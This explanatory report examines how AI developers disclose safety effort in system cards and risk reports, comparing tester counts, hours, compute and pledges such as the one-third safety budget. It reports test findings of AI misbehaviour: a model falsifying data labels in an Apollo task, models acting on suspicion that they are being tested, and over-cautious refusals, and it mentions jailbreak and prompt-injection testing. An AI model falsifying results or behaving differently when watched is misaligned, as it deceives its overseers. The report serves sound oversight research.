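# How AI developers report the effort they put into safety

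## What safety effort is and where developers report it

Safety effort is the people, time, computing power and money that a developer puts into making a model safe and testing its safety. Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous behaviour, and they usually publish a document describing the testing with each major model. Frontier developers, whose models are at or near the highest capability available at the time, publish the longest ones. Two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, call the document a system card, and some others call it a model card or a technical report. System cards contain a lot about what the tests found and much less about the effort behind them.

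An effort figure is a published number for safety effort, such as a count of testers or days. A result figure is a published number for what the testing found, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports both in a passage on Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, which is an organisation given access to a developer's model to test it. The effort figure is the three days for which Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra. The result figures are for a simulated research task, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The number of runs affects how precise the rate is, but does not measure labour or time.

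The effort figure affects how much can be concluded from this result. Apollo found that Astra's outputs often included a suspicion that it was being tested, and did so in about half of all samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

### The units

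A head count does not show how long each person worked, and a total can hide an uneven spread across phases. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI counted more than 100 outside testers over four phases, with ten in the first. Some head counts that appear beside safety claims are of people who were not safety testers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions nearly 200 early-access partners in the same sentence as its safety evaluations, but these partners gave feedback on real use cases.

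Hours measure total labour, so ten people working for one day count the same as one person working for ten. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 through more than 1,000 hours of outside red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model behave harmfully, to find its faults). A total like this doesn't show who did the work or whether it includes time spent reading instructions or writing up findings. Some figures in hours measure how fast a model succeeded, which is a result rather than effort. When OpenAI set Astra to attack a web browser, the model had its first working exploit after 29 hours, running with up to 64 subordinate agents while human experts only supervised.

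Calendar days measure how long testing lasted. For an outside evaluator, the relevant period is the access window, which runs from first working access to the model until findings are due. A three-day window can involve one person's work or thirty people's. Access can also vary during the window. Apollo had high-throughput access to a version with visible reasoning for only two of its three days.

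Staff figures are given as either safety headcount or full-time equivalents (FTEs). Safety headcount is the number of employees whose main work is safety, under a stated definition of safety work, so it leaves out an engineer who spends one day a week on it. FTEs include that engineer's time by adding up fractions of working years, but someone has to estimate the fractions. Both figures normally describe a whole company at one date and do not show how much of that labour went into any particular model.

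Compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run or test models, is the least familiar unit. OpenAI reports it in A100e GPU-hours, each equal to an hour on Nvidia's A100 chip or the equivalent on another chip. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported over 700,000 such hours for automated searches for universal jailbreaks, attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. Eight weeks later, the figure for Astra was 200,000, or roughly a thousand A100s running for eight days. The Astra estimate covers only one measured portion of the automated testing and, within that portion, excludes the models that did the attacking. OpenAI called it a partial accounting and added that better attack programs get more out of the same compute. The two figures would be comparable only if the earlier one had the same exclusions, so the lower figure may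 not reflect a real cut.

Measuring effort in money can combine labour, chips and contractors' fees into a single sum, but that sum also changes with salaries and chip prices. A developer that pays its researchers twice as much as a rival appears to make twice the effort, even if both do the same amount of work.

### One campaign in five units

Suppose a developer recruits 100 outside testers, and each works 12 hours over three weeks (15 business days). Together they work 1,200 hours, or two thirds of a staff-year at 1,800 hours a year. At an assumed fee of $100 an hour, they cost $120,000.

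| Unit | Figure | Impression it is likely to give |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 testers | A large effort with many points of view |
| Hours | 1,200 hours | Substantial, though hard to picture |
| Calendar time | 15 business days | Unhurried testing |
| Staff | 0.67 of a staff-year | Less than one employee |
| Money | $120,000 | Trivial for a large company |

All five figures are correct. Each tester worked for a day and a half, and ten people working eight-hour days could have done the same amount of work in the same three weeks. A developer's press office would presumably cite the first row, and a critic the fourth.

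A reader who has only one or two of these figures often cannot work out the rest. For example, "100 testers over 15 business days" leaves out the average time per tester, so the total could be 100 hours if each tester spent one hour, or 12,000 hours if they all worked full time.

### Who the testers are

OpenAI has used outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a campaign. Staff first decide which risks to test for, using early evaluation results, known problem areas and the capabilities they expect of the new model, and then choose testers to match. For GPT-4, the priorities included natural science, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously. For DALL-E 3, misleading images and bias mattered more, so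 the company wanted testers with different experience. Testers may be individual specialists, academic groups or firms that sell red teaming as a service.

Next, staff choose which version of the model to give testers. Testing an early version, before the company adds safeguards, gives a first view of the model's emerging abilities and risks. However, it generally does not show everything the finished model will be able to do, and the findings may be obsolete by release. A late version is closer to what the public will get but leaves less time to fix problems. A total of testing hours therefore combines hours that are not equivalent.

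The testers then receive instructions, which may be open-ended or may specify the domains and the kinds of attacker to imagine. They also receive an interface, which may be the finished product, direct programmatic access, or a special platform that shows several outputs side by side. Testers record each finding in a set format, commonly the prompt, the model's response, a category, and a rating of how serious the risk is.

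After the campaign, staff decide whether each finding breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. They also turn some findings into automated tests. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the red teamers' and used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the offending requests.

A published count of outside testers omits the employees who planned the testing campaign, built the interface and sorted the results. It also doesn't reflect how useful the prompts remain in later tests. Ahmad and colleagues' list of things a developer might disclose about a campaign includes the versions tested, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples, but not hours or head counts.

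### Denominators and boundaries

Two thirds of a staff-year is hard to judge without a total to compare it with. In a hypothetical company of 3,000 employees, it is about 0.02 per cent of a year's labour. It is 0.11 per cent of the annual labour of the company's 600 researchers, and over 3 per cent of that of a 20-person safety-testing team. The choice of total also affects how the share changes over time. If the company hires 1,000 salespeople, the safety team's share of all staff falls even if nobody leaves the team, while its share of research staff stays the same.

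For compute, too, the percentage depends on the total chosen. The 200,000 GPU-hours for Astra could be compared with the compute used to train that model, all the compute the company used for research that year, or its total compute, including the chips that serve customers. The last would normally give the smallest percentage.

What counts as safety is harder to settle. OpenAI's account of Astra's safeguards describes training the model to refuse dangerous requests, using programs to monitor conversations as they happen, suspending suspicious accounts, vetting users who want fuller access, and securing the company's own infrastructure. A narrow definition of safety effort might include only the refusal training, while a broad one would include all five, along with much of what other companies call content moderation and information security. The monitoring has what OpenAI calls a "significant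 compute cost". It runs whenever customers use the model with tools, so a total that included it would grow with sales even if nobody did any more testing.

Training effort is hard to count for a different reason. OpenAI says its work on aligning Astra (getting the model to act as intended) spans all of training, from choosing data to grading answers. Much of that work presumably makes the model more useful as well as safer. Red teaming can also serve both purposes. Ahmad and colleagues report that during tests of GPT-4o's speech, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. This was both a fraud risk and a product defect, and the same data helped OpenAI measure how well the model handled different accents. The hours spent on this testing could be counted as safety work, product work, or both.

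Developers also have to decide how to count work that prepares for future models. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity experts to prepare for future models more dangerous than Astra in biology. Attendance came to at most 50 person-days. OpenAI could count those days toward Astra, its successor or general overheads, and readers can interpret the figure only if OpenAI states the rule it used.

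### The documents

The oldest of the current formats had a different purpose. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that released models should come with a record of one or two pages, which they called a model card. The team, most of it at Google, presented the paper at a conference in January 2019. Their concern was with systems such as face recognition that failed more often for some groups of people than for others, and the remedy they wanted was a set of test results broken down by group. Their template has nine sections:

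- model details
- intended use
- factors (the groups and conditions that might affect performance)
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

None of the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues proposed for a model card covers how many people tested the model or for how long. The closest information they mention is the pay and instructions given to workers who label data, which they assigned to the dataset's separate documentation.

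A system card covers the product around the model as well as the model itself, including filters and monitors, and is far longer than a model card. A review of one recent Anthropic release, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, puts the card at more than 200 pages and calls it both a model card and a system card. Some developers instead publish a technical report, which is closer to a research paper and may cover safety in one chapter among several. These documents can change after publication. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in the month of its release, correcting some health scores and adding two models. The card's account of safeguards summarizes an internal report, which contains details the company considers unsuitable for release.

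Risk reports are newer than system cards, and make an argument about how much danger a developer's models pose overall instead of going through the tests one by one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, is built around a threat model and specific pathways to harm. Anthropic now also issues general risk reports periodically. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that the August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, and he thought it disclosed a good deal that the company had no obligation to reveal.

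Developers follow no common format for this reporting. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. The paper's scheme for scoring such documents gives 25 of 100 points to safety evaluation, spread over topics such as jailbreaks and deception. Red-teaming results earn one point, and the scheme has no item for the people, hours or money behind the tests.

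## What developers publish about safety testing and what they leave out

### Tester counts from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Developers have reported the number of outside testers for longer than any other measure of safety effort. OpenAI reported more than 50 for GPT-4 in March 2023, with expertise in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. In August 2024, it reported more than 100 for GPT-4o, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages between them. Languages mattered more than usual for this model because it could hold spoken conversations.

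The GPT-4o testers worked in four phases of 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. These numbers add up to 170, so if the overall total was close to 100, many people worked in more than one phase. OpenAI said which version of the model each phase tested, but not how many hours the testers worked.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that more than 400 outside testers had spent over 9,000 hours red teaming the model, an average of about 22 hours each. The total is about five staff-years, at 1,800 hours a year. OpenAI also reported that Microsoft's AI red team had used more than 70 security and safety experts to test the model. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and sells access to its models, so these experts were outsiders only in that another company employed them. The two head counts may overlap.

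### One card, campaign by campaign

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published three weeks before the GPT-5 card, gives no overall total but describes individual testing campaigns in much more detail. It covers a model that can browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, so most of the human testing in the card concerns biology.

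Sixteen red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get past the model's safeguards. All had taken part in earlier biosafety campaigns for OpenAI. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and flagged another 69 that seemed safe but deserved a second look, including 25 in which the model had been too cautious. Of the 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed the fault or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. The submissions average 11 per person, but OpenAI didn't report how many hours this group worked, so the count measures what the testers produced and not how much work it took.

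OpenAI did give hours for three smaller efforts. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested for 40 hours over two weeks and found three partial vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that defeated some but not all layers of defence. Two virologists from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent about 10 hours testing what the model knew and would reveal, though the wording could mean 10 hours each or 10 hours in total. OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use a version without refusal training for three to five hours each. The three efforts total 71 to 95 hours, or roughly two weeks of work for one person.

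A study of novices probably took more human time than any other work in the card, but OpenAI gave no total for it. OpenAI asked participants to spend at least a day getting used to the agent and then take two 60-minute quizzes on making a biological weapon, one with the agent and one without. The results include 86 quiz scores on abrin, a plant poison, and 81 on anthrax. If nobody took more than two quizzes, at least 84 people took part. The quizzes took up to 167 hours in all, and one eight-hour practice day per person would add about 670 hours. OpenAI published the sample sizes because they determine how precise the results are, but readers can also use them to roughly estimate the effort.

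OpenAI gives neither a head count nor hours for the other outside work in the card. The UK AI Security Institute went through four rounds of attacks and fixes with OpenAI, and found seven universal jailbreaks that also worked on early versions of the agent. Experts from Signature Science, a contractor with national security experience, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. "Several organizations" specialising in cybersecurity tested it for prompt injection, an attack in which a web page or document contains hidden instructions for the model. OpenAI did not name them and withheld the details of their attacks to avoid helping future attackers.

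The 71 to 95 hours for ChatGPT agent cannot be compared with the 9,000 hours for GPT-5 to judge how thoroughly OpenAI tested each model. The GPT-5 figure covers all of the company's outside red teaming for that model, while the ChatGPT agent figure covers three of at least eight efforts.

### Anthropic's exercises

Anthropic's cards also give their clearest effort figures for biology. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a tabletop exercise that paired five biologists with specialists in using language models. Each of the five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence for crops against an engineered fungus. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. If all nine worked the full 16 hours, they spent 144 hours in total, not counting the time independent experts spent grading the plans.

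The exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, was apparently larger. In the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes results for two scenarios, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, each with 16 participants who again had 16 hours. If nobody took part in both, this was 32 people and 512 hours, more than three times as much as two months earlier. However, Anthropic may have counted participants differently in the two cards, since the first describes its teams by their biologists.

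In the same passage of the 5.2 card, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with Claude Opus 5.5. These figures measure how much the model helped, though they are easy to mistake for time spent testing. Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's decision that the model had not reached the next danger threshold in biology, but he wanted to know what score would have crossed it and doubted that the method would give advance warning of a model that did. Recruiting more participants would not solve either problem.

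Some of Anthropic's other counts also need careful reading. For a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with 57 people who work on machine learning in biology. Its partner, Dyno Therapeutics, had collected their results over the eight years since 2018, so these people did not take part in testing this model.

The expert red teaming of Mythos 5.1 shows why reporting the number of experts is useful even when it is small. Two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. With so few raters, replacing one could change the conclusion considerably. Anthropic's own STEM fellows also took part in red teaming for the first time, and the account of their work describes what they tried but not how many there were.

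Anthropic says that models that do not push the frontier may go without "high-effort forms of investigation" such as uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, because such trials would be unlikely to change its assessment of the risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes that model as one that does not advance the company's capability frontier. If a card for such a model listed fewer hours than the card for Mythos 5.1, the difference could follow from this policy and would not show that Anthropic had become less careful.

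Testing can also cover more than one product. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and when Anthropic announced the original pair in June 2026, it applied the results of its alignment assessment of Mythos 5 to Fable 5. Anyone adding up effort across products would need to count that assessment only once. Tests of the safeguards would still count separately, because the safeguards differ.

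### Hours in announcements and news reports

Figures for hours of testing also appear outside the cards, often without their definitions. SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty, a programme that pays people for the faults they find, had tested Claude Fable 5 for more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreaks. The figure appears to be the one eWeek gave for the model. Quartz (2026) reported that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations had red teamed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "thousands of hours", also without finding a universal jailbreak.

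These reports can all be accurate. The bounty may have taken 1,000 hours and the work of governments and contractors several thousand more, or the larger figure may include the smaller. It matters which is true because the hours are of different kinds. A company that commissions red teaming can agree the hours in advance and assign people to particular risks. Bug bounty participants usually choose their own targets and working time, so the count depends on what they record or what the company infers from its usage logs.

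### xAI and Meta

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contains very little about human testers. The company built a set of harmful requests, translated it into six languages and arrived at "thousands of queries", which it also tried with jailbreaks attached. Another model judged whether Grok 4 had refused. Most of the remaining tests are public benchmarks, including a set of 1,000 questions on whether a model lies under pressure and 40 hacking challenges.

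Much of the human effort behind these results came from the outside researchers who wrote the benchmarks. xAI compares Grok 4 with human experts on two biology tests, both of them published benchmarks with human scores. Using such tests is reasonable and makes it easier to compare models, but it also lets a developer report many results after doing little new work of its own. xAI relied on third-party testing to conclude that Grok 4 was less capable than a human professional at carrying out a complete cyberattack, but did not name the testers or say how many there were or how many hours they worked.

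Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models gives the number of employees who took part in a safety test, a type of figure that is rare elsewhere. Meta recruited 62 volunteers from its own staff, half of them experts and half novices, to test whether the model made people better at hacking. These employees were subjects in the experiment, so the count does not show how many people designed and ran Meta's safety tests.

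### Which figures recur

The table lists effort figures for specific testing exercises by OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. A dash means the developer's account of that exercise doesn't include the figure.

| Developer and model | Testers | People | Time | Other counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 (2023) | Outside experts | More than 50 | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) | Outside red teamers | More than 100 | – | 45 languages, 29 countries, 4 phases |
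| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (2025) | Red teamers with biosafety doctorates | 16 | – | 179 submissions |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | FAR.AI | – | 40 hours over 2 weeks | – |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | SecureBio, whole assessment | 8 | – | 55 test questions |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | SecureBio virologists | 2 | About 10 hours | – |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Invited biology experts | 7 | 3–5 hours each | – |
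| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | UK AI Security Institute | – | – | 4 rounds |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Unnamed cybersecurity organisations | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | All outside red teamers | More than 400 | More than 9,000 hours | – |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Microsoft's AI red team | More than 70 | – | – |
| xAI, Grok 4 (2025) | Unnamed outside cyber testers | – | – | – |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 (2026) | Biologists in tabletop exercise | 5, plus model specialists | 16 hours | 5 teams |
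| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 (2026), as quoted by Mowshowitz | Participants in tabletop exercise | 16 per scenario | 16 hours | 2 scenarios |

Few rows in the table give both the number of people involved and the time they spent, and most of those that do describe small exercises in biology. One likely reason is that these exercises resemble scientific experiments, in which researchers normally report how many people took part and for how long. Open-ended red teaming has no such convention. The ChatGPT agent card doesn't give counts of languages and countries like those reported for GPT-4o, although OpenAI did test ChatGPT agent in several languages using translated questions.

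Developers name their outside evaluators more consistently than they publish figures about them. Anthropic's accounts of Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 all mention METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on long tasks. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) also names Frontier Design, which ran the tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.1.

Naming an outside evaluator can suggest a broader check than the evaluator made. METR (2026) used five tasks to study whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, with access spread over 10 business days. METR did not try to verify whether the model stayed within the thresholds in Anthropic's policies, or to assess its alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 accurately reports that external testing was consistent with the company's own conclusion about AI research. A reader who saw only METR's name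 in the announcement could easily assume that METR had checked the model's safety in general.

Credits can also be incomplete when a card first appears. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then two days later added a note that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had contributed to one of its virology tests. A count of the outside bodies involved would therefore differ between the two versions.

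### Tests that AI systems run

AI systems now do much of the testing, and developers report it in units that don't convert to a fixed number of human hours. Anthropic's most comprehensive alignment test is an automated behavioural audit, which puts a model through simulated scenarios to see whether it deceives users, helps with misuse or oversteps its instructions. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit of Opus 5.5 used roughly 2,000 scenarios. Anthropic described the same suite as covering "thousands".

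Scenarios vary in size, from a short conversation to a long programming task, and running one ten times takes about ten times the resources of running it once. Anthropic has extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. The company could therefore do more testing from one model to the next while the number of scenarios stayed the same or fell. The number of scenarios also does not show how much time staff spent writing them or reading the results.

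Developers report many automated results as a share of transcripts, the records of individual test runs. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined one such figure in the card for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10 for signs that the tested model thought it was in a test and acted on that belief. For Mythos 5.2, 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema found Anthropic's wording confusing and its disclosure incomplete, and argued that the company had given little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour. These percentages also don't show how much testing Anthropic did, because they would be the same if it had run ten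 times as many transcripts with the same outcome.

The number of runs is closer to a measure of effort. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used more than 100 hacking challenges and ran each one 16 times, for a total of at least 1,600 runs. It also ran 138 trials on two simulated computer networks, with 30 on one and 16 on the other in each of three conditions. Someone with access to the same tests could estimate what these runs would cost to repeat. But the runs differ so much in length that adding the two counts would not give a meaningful total.

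Automated testing can be measured in a common unit, computing power, but the GPU-hours OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cover only part of that testing.

Automated tests still need people at several points. For one biology test of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had an earlier model grade the answers and compared its grades with a biosecurity expert's. For another, 19 scientists with doctorates answered the questions so that OpenAI could compare their scores with ChatGPT agent's. OpenAI's in-house cybersecurity expert judged how much skill each hacking challenge required. OpenAI mentions these people in the system card to explain how it arrived at the scores, but does not report how many hours any of them worked.

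The contents page of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 card lists a section in which Claude reviews the company's alignment assessment. If staff used to do some of that reviewing, the human hours behind a card could fall while the total amount of checking rose, and a developer that published only human hours would appear to be checking less.

### The measures that are missing

Neither the ChatGPT agent card nor the Grok 4 card gives a figure for safety headcount, staff hours, total compute for safety testing, or the money spent on it. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI mentions a team that fixes newly discovered vulnerabilities, an operations team that reviewed and banned red teamers' accounts as a drill, and several internal security teams, but it doesn't give their sizes. OpenAI also says that its work on biological and chemical safeguards began more than a year before the launch, but not how many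 people worked on them.

Tester counts and outside hours leave out a developer's own employees, who do most of the testing. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, though these may not have taken most of the hours, since an automated test can take little staff time once someone has built it. If a developer doubled its outside testers while halving its internal team, its published figures would show an increase.

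Contract workers' contribution to safety is also hard to measure. Anthropic recruits people through data-work platforms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and for comparing answers to improve its models. Its general statement about these workers covers fair pay and workplace standards, but not how many there are or what share of their time goes to safety.

Developers publish almost nothing about what they spend on safety testing. METR disclosed that its agreement with Anthropic for the Opus 5.5 evaluation was unpaid, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The disclosure is meant to let readers judge METR's independence, but it also shows a problem with using spending to measure effort. An unpaid evaluation adds nothing to the developer's spending on outside testing, even if the evaluator works on it for weeks.

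### Two measurements of disclosure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University first published in 2023, measures how open AI companies are in general. It gives each company one point for each of 100 indicators that the company satisfies. In the 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the compute they used for training, and how people used their models after release.

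Part of the fall may come from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data, what they publish about usage and how they monitor it. It also scored several companies for the first time, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Tougher indicators and less open newcomers could lower the average even if no company had become more secretive. Separating these effects would require comparing the same companies on the indicators that stayed the same.

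The index has little to do with safety effort. Of its original 2023 indicators, those closest to effort cover the compute used to build a model, how long development took, and the pay and working conditions of the people who prepared the data. A company could satisfy all of these without revealing how many people tested the model for safety or how long they spent on it. The drop from 58 to 40 is therefore weak evidence about whether effort figures have become rarer.

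In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov and colleagues reviewed 100 model cards and found that safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half of them. They also built an automated system that collects a model's public documents and uses the consensus of several language models to score how complete they are. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than three dollars in total. The models lost the most points for missing information on deception, hallucination (making up facts) and child safety.

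xAI comes out very differently in the two studies. It was near the top in the *Atlas*, with a score of about 80 per cent, and shared last place in the Stanford index. The choice of criteria probably explains much of the gap. The *Atlas* gives a quarter of its points to safety evaluation, and the Grok 4 card does report results on deception, biology and cyberattacks. The Stanford index gives much more weight to data, computing resources and what happens after release, about which the card contains little. The two studies also differ in who does the scoring, and language models may give credit for a brief mention of a topic where a human reader would want more.

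Neither study tracks individual effort figures from one card to the next, which would reveal when a figure had disappeared. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, comes closer because it compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are, not how safe the models are.

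## The case for publishing effort figures

People who want developers to publish effort figures usually start from a view about how much effort developers should put into safety. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, told CBS News that companies should devote "like a third" of their computing power to safety research. CBS asked the AI companies in its report what share they devoted to safety research, and none gave a number.

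### The one-third proposal

The best-known version of Hinton's demand comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The 25 authors include three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Insurance Journal was among the first to report the proposal, in *Governments and Firms Should Spend More on AI Safety, Say Top Researchers* (October 2023), and *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024. To show how little attention safety was getting, Bengio and colleagues cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about it.

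The paper lists nine areas of research that the money should go to. They include testing for dangerous capabilities and understanding how models work internally, but also robustness (reliable behaviour in new situations) and reducing bias. A company that made its model more reliable for paying customers could plausibly count much of the cost as spending on robustness.

Measuring whether a company had met the target would require deciding how to count this kind of mixed work and what belongs in an AI research and development budget. Bengio and colleagues settled neither question. Suppose a company spends $9 billion a year on AI research and development, including $4 billion on training the models it sells and $2 billion on work in the nine areas. Its safety share is 22 per cent, well short of a third. If the company treats the training as a production cost and leaves it out, the share rises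 to 40 per cent.

The wording also leaves the intended ratio unclear. Bengio and colleagues describe a third of the budget as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but capabilities would get twice as much as safety if all the rest went to them.

Hinton has since stated the target in computing power instead of money, and his figure has varied. BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024) gives it as 20 to 30 per cent, while he told CBS a third. In October 2026, Bengio (2026) complained in an open letter in the publication Transformer that companies had made safety research a lower priority. His main request was that researchers leave frontier companies if they truly prioritised safety.

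The most detailed successor to the proposal is *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In August 2026 it proposed that the US government set minimum shares for how frontier developers use their compute, for example 70 per cent for serving outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research. The safety share is more demanding than the earlier proposal's third, because it is a share of all the company's compute, including the chips that serve customers. Safety research would get five sixths of the 30 per cent left after serving customers.

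In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a developer that starts with 50 per cent of its compute in capability research, 5 per cent in safety research and 45 per cent serving customers. This split is an assumption, not a measurement of any company. Under it, safety gets one eleventh of research compute, so a rule giving safety one third would more than triple its share.

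### Enforcing pledges

Bengio and colleagues asked companies to spend the money but did not ask them to publish accounts proving that they had. The argument for publication also relies on the fact that developers sometimes make promises about inputs, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to put 20 per cent of the compute it had then secured into superintelligence alignment. A promise puts little pressure on a company unless other people can tell when the company breaks it, which they can't do if the inputs are secret. A company that makes such a promise should therefore publish the figures needed to check it.

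On its own, this argument gives companies no reason to publish if they have promised nothing, and it may even discourage them from making promises. Publication also does no more than expose a broken promise, and someone still has to penalize the company for breaking it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, studied how much outsiders can learn about whether companies keep their word. Sixteen companies had signed up to eight voluntary commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as red teaming, security and watermarking. The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator its own public documents showed it had met. Two of them separately scored every company on every indicator, using documents available by the end of 2024. They agreed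 on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team published the scores in August 2025.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 per cent. A low score could mean that a company had done little, or that it had done the work without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything publicly, which Wang and colleagues considered a basic flaw in the design. They recommended that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify, for example in a transparency report six months after signing. They did not accept companies' claims without evidence. Salesforce, for instance, cited its bug bounty as meeting a commitment but got no credit because it didn't specify that the bounty covered its AI systems.

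One indicator, whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, came close to measuring effort. A company could pass by showing that the team had either adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, and the evidence Wang and colleagues cite for them concerns authority, namely safety assessments before launch and permission to block malicious users. OpenAI failed this indicator despite having the highest overall score. The commitments didn't specify an amount of red teaming, so the researchers could score whether a company did it but not whether it did enough, and they asked how much the government had wanted.

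The study is good evidence that promises without reporting requirements are hard to check. It supports publishing effort figures only for promises about effort. Most of the 30 indicators concern actions such as watermarking images or paying for bug reports, and a company can prove it does these things without saying how many people worked on them.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable alternative. The retreat strengthens the case for binding rules more than the case for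 publishing effort figures, since the institute's reviewers found out about it without such figures.

### Comparing companies

A second argument for publishing effort figures is that they can be compared across companies when test results can't. Developers design many of their own tests and run them on different versions of their models. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from FAR.AI, found that companies rarely test a model both before and after adding safeguards. If one company publishes a refusal rate from before and another from after, comparing the two numbers reveals little about which model is safer. An hour or a full-time researcher is the same unit at every company.

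Effort figures can be compared only if companies count in the same way, and the Future of Life Institute has tried to get them to do so through a survey. It asks each company for the approximate number of full-time equivalent researchers and research engineers on each technical safety team, with each person counted once, under their main team. It also asks companies to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks, from longer-term research.

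Five companies returned the 2026 survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team working on product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work without giving their sizes. Z.ai got an F for risk assessment, while those three got between D+ and C+. Disclosing staff numbers therefore didn't go with a better grade, though one disclosure is too few to show a pattern.

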